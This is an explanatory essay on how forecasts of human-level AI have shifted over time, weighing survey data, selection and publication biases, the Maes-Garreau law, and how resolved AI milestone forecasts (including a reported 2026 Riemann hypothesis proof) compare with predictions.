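| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2068 |

From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for human-level AI stayed about the same, so the number of years until that date shrank roughly as fast as time passed. In 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. Neither result fits the claim that human-level AI is always predicted to be the same number of years away.

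The 2019 figure is the least comparable. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that outperform typical paid workers at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The second target is easier, so the researchers surveyed in 2019 may really have been a little more pessimistic than those surveyed in 2016.

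The jump in 2023 does not seem to come from a change in the sample. Grace and colleagues extended the survey from two publication venues to six, but found no notable effect on opinion. The wording of the question mattered far more. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. The 24-year horizon combines the two. The direction of change is much clearer than the date. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined horizon of about 37 years in 2022, and researchers also moved their date for automating all occupations, which sounds like almost the same event, from 2164 to 2116.

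The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so researchers were probably reacting to new evidence, which someone who always says "twenty years" would not do. But their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, which is puzzling because forecasts for 32 narrower tasks in the same surveys moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away. Part of the 13-year change may reflect a general change of mood.

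Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence on whether individuals change their predictions. They recontacted respondents from 2016 and matched the answers of 49 who had answered the same question both times. The group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, or 14 years later in little more than three years. If the group had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, the date would have moved by about three years. Under Laplace's rule, it would have moved by about seven. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but individuals' dates may have been moving even though the averages were stable from 2016 to 2022.

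Results since 2023 depend heavily on who is forecasting. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2047 from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 2050 from its expert panel. Both dates are close to the 2023 researcher survey's 2047, although the questions differed. Forecasts on the website Metaculus moved much further. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for definitions of AI that include robotics.

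People close to the AI safety community also expect human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Many of them presumably took part because they already thought AI was important, so they are a poor guide to wider opinion. But their answers show that expecting human-level AI within about five years is now common in at least one well-informed group.

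Defenders of the old saying could still cite the 2023 researchers and the 2026 panels, who all put AI 21 to 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular. But the researchers arrived at that range by moving their date closer, after years of putting AI about 40 years away.

Some people may still keep predicting that human-level AI is a fixed number of years away, perhaps far fewer than twenty. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Identifying such a habit takes several forecasts of the same event by the same person, like Good's, rather than one, and large surveys rarely provide them. Zhang and colleagues believed that their survey was the first to go back to the same respondents.

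## Allowing for who predicts and what gets published

Most people whose predictions AI Impacts collected had chosen to work on AI or to write about its future. People who expect AI soon have more reason to do either, so the predicted dates may be too early even if everyone is honest. In 2015 AI Impacts concluded that predictions of human-level AI are probably too early by roughly decades. But it based that estimate on differences between the predictions of small groups, and recent AI milestones have mostly arrived earlier than forecasters predicted.

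### Optimists in the field

People's predictions of when human-level AI will arrive depend partly on what they know and partly on their temperament. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and more likely still to choose AGI research. If so, experts would predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random.

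Suppose well-informed people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the most optimistic tenth become AI researchers. On average, the researchers expect AI about 18 years earlier than the whole group does, while everyone else expects it about 2 years later. This is why AI Impacts attributes most of any such gap between the two groups to the smaller one.

The real gap is about as large. Among late predictions, the median date predicted by AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. AI Impacts had not checked whether this was because the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier. It treated the gap as roughly the largest that selection could produce, and allowed several more decades for the gap between AI researchers and people outside the field.

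AGI researchers may also predict earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts accepted that it could not rule this out, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers provides only indirect evidence. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI, though they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than the others. Expertise seems unlikely to explain that gap, so groups of researchers can evidently differ by a decade for other reasons.

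The bias affects the overall median only if optimistic groups make more than their share of predictions. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 late predictions, and about 40% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. But if all the late predictors had been other AI researchers, the median would have been 2051, nine years later than the actual 2042. A correction of "decades" requires treating people outside AI as the unbiased group. The late data include only six such people, not counting six futurists who were as optimistic as the AGI researchers.

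### Which predictions reach print

People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". Someone who expects AI in ten years has more to write about than someone who expects it in 120 years, and a publisher will probably want the book. A person who thinks AI will never come may also find an audience.

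This should affect surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering is quick and anonymous. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements by similar people.

| Survey | Mainly asked | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
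| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts estimated very roughly that publication makes the median prediction less than a decade too early. A bias in that direction is plausible, but the table gives little evidence of its size. Kruel's interviews count both as surveys and as statements, so the first two rows largely compare people with themselves. The 23-year difference for Bainbridge's survey depends on a median of 2062 for statements by "others", but AI Impacts elsewhere gives their late median as 2101. With that figure, the survey is 16 years earlier than the statements. This leaves the seven-year difference for AGI-09,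 a survey of AGI researchers, and three surveys that fall inside ranges of up to 32 years.

The comparison may also understate the bias. Many of the surveys asked directly for the year in which AI becomes as likely as not, whereas the minPY of a public statement is only an upper bound on that year. The people who made the statements may therefore have expected AI sooner than the table implies.

Survey organisers can check for some of these problems. In 2023 only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part, but the invitation described the topic vaguely and offered $50. Those who saw a question nearly always answered it, and only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. The organisers also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry and heavily cited researchers were less likely to respond, but most such characteristics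 had no significant link with the forecasts. A survey like this avoids most of the publication bias, but not the effect of optimists joining the field, because all its respondents are AI researchers.

### Predictions that AI will not arrive

The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original MIRI dataset listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor. If collectors record predictions that AI will arrive by 2029 and ignore predictions that it won't, the collection looks more optimistic than the people in it.

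The dataset also contained several predictions of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. Whoever recorded the answers kept only "within 70 years", so the figure reflects the wording of the question more than the group's views. These predictions may even have lengthened the typical horizon in the dataset, since 70 years is more than twice the median of 30.

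AI Impacts tried to remove these errors, but some of the same bias can enter before anyone collects the data. It imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median recorded prediction is therefore around 2025, even though the median author expects AI around 2050.

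The comparison of early and late predictions has this problem too. Kapor's side of the bet has a maxIY but no minPY, so it has no horizon and the comparison excludes it even when the dataset includes it.

### Predicting AI just before one's own death

The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict that exciting technologies will arrive around the end of their own lives. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed it and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and each had picked a date close to their seventieth birthday. The story comes from Kelly, who heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

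If everyone predicted that AI would arrive the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would put it 50 years away and a 70-year-old 10 years away, and the correlation between age and predicted years until AI would be −1. In the MIRI dataset, the correlation is −0.017. With about 55 predictions, the underlying correlation could be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.25, so there could be a weak tendency but not a strong one.

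Armstrong and Sotala tested the law in another way and found that 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is little evidence for the law, because about 11 would have fallen in that ten-year window if the dates had been spread evenly over the 50 years around each person's expected death.

AI Impacts suggested that the law might still hold for mind copying, which could save the person who predicts it from dying more directly than human-level AI could. The result is some evidence against one form of wishful thinking in AI forecasts, but people may also expect AI early because they look forward to it for other reasons. AI Impacts proposed testing this by checking whether people who think AI will benefit society also expect it sooner.

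### The misread column

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that AI researchers had no useful knowledge about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016 Grace found that the result rested on a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column that separated experts from non-experts.

It did have eight columns for how each person had reached their prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. The column was marked for 62 of the 95 predictions and blank for the other 33, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper. Sotala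 thought they must have misread the column this way, and both agreed that the finding was based on an error.

The supposed non-experts therefore included AI researchers who had given reasons for their dates, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, was classed as an expert. Five people were classed as both experts and non-experts, though their entries made up only a little over 10% of the data. Grace counted about ten obviously doubtful entries and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons.

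Armstrong and Sotala's comparison mostly separated people who gave reasons from people who didn't, and the same person may give reasons in one interview but not the next. When AI Impacts sorted people by occupation instead, the groups looked different. This removes one argument against expert forecasts but doesn't support them, since the differences could come from optimism as easily as from knowledge.

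### How a lasting bias hides changes

A bias that shortens horizons by ten years in every period cancels out when periods are compared. But a bias can also hide a real change. Suppose that a tenth of AI researchers expected AI within 30 years in 1965, and that half of them did in 2010. If only those people publish dates, the published horizons all lie between 0 and 30 years in both periods and may look much the same, even though opinion has changed a lot. There is some evidence of this kind of selection, because researchers in Michie's 1972 poll were less optimistic than the people who published dates.

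Similar horizons also don't show whether the forecasts are too early or too late. A 30-year forecast made in 1970 gives 2000, and one made in 2010 gives 2040. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the older forecast will have been 30 years too early and the newer one 10 years too late.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nearer milestones partly test whether AI forecasts predict progress too soon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have been settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

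| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The same advances in language models lie behind all four tests, so the tests are not independent, but an earlier contest gave a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023, in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters had not.

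The AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but they may have been more optimistic rather than better informed. Climate experts in the same tournament were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Their forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In all six cases, the specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which is what one would expect if people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it, as AI Impacts supposed.

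The surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded them in 2023 and found that the 2016 respondents had put six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents had put all nine that had happened by then too late. But none of the 2022 forecasts named a year before 2024, so any milestone that had happened by 2023 had to count as forecast too late. This bias is the reverse of the one that makes failed predictions look short. Stronger evidence of error is that eight of the 32 milestones arrived at a time to which the respondents had given less than a 10% chance, when only about three should have. Some of the eight had happened before the survey, so the error was partly that respondents hadn't kept up with recent progress.

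### A famous unsolved problem

The 2023 survey asked when AI, given several famous open questions in mathematics, would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". Its examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of this by 2050, 27 years after the survey. Of the 39 tasks in the survey, respondents expected this one to take longest.

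The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is on the Millennium list. On 20 November 2026, about three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof he had found with its model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof may not meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Even if AI first solves such a problem alone in 2030, the survey's date will have been 20 years too late.

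More recent forecasters were also surprised. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, considered an easier condition, that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some of the low answers reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Haste probably doesn't explain the low answers, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), though they were predicting a proof that AI found independently and that a peer-reviewed journal had published.

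At least one person had expected faster progress. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted in 2020 that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke, since he had only two data points, but his forecast now looks cautious. People retell forecasts like this because they turned out well, so this one is weak evidence of how often such extrapolations work.

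Adding decades to forecasters' dates, as the 2015 conclusion might suggest, would have made most of these recent milestone forecasts less accurate. AI Impacts could still be right that optimists are overrepresented, because optimists can expect AI earlier than their colleagues do and still predict dates that are too late.

### From milestones to human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI could be too late for the same reasons as the milestone forecasts, but they need not be. The 2023 survey's definition of human-level AI covers every task, so the date depends on the slowest one. Proving a theorem years earlier than forecast does not help a machine install the wiring in a new house, which respondents put 17 years away. Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Several of the more optimistic members of LEAP gave this as a reason for their forecasts.

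The researchers also seem to have misjudged which tasks are hard. They put the unsolved mathematics problem at 2050, three years after human-level AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean that human-level AI was already here or very close only if they had this order right. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when he wrote. People who cannot rank the tasks may put the last one much too early or much too late.

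Good milestone forecasts would help settle some disagreements about human-level AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected it before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so later scores are some evidence for or against their view. Other people expect human-level AI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, this doubt is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI will take several decades. Both could predict every benchmark score correctly and still disagree by decades.
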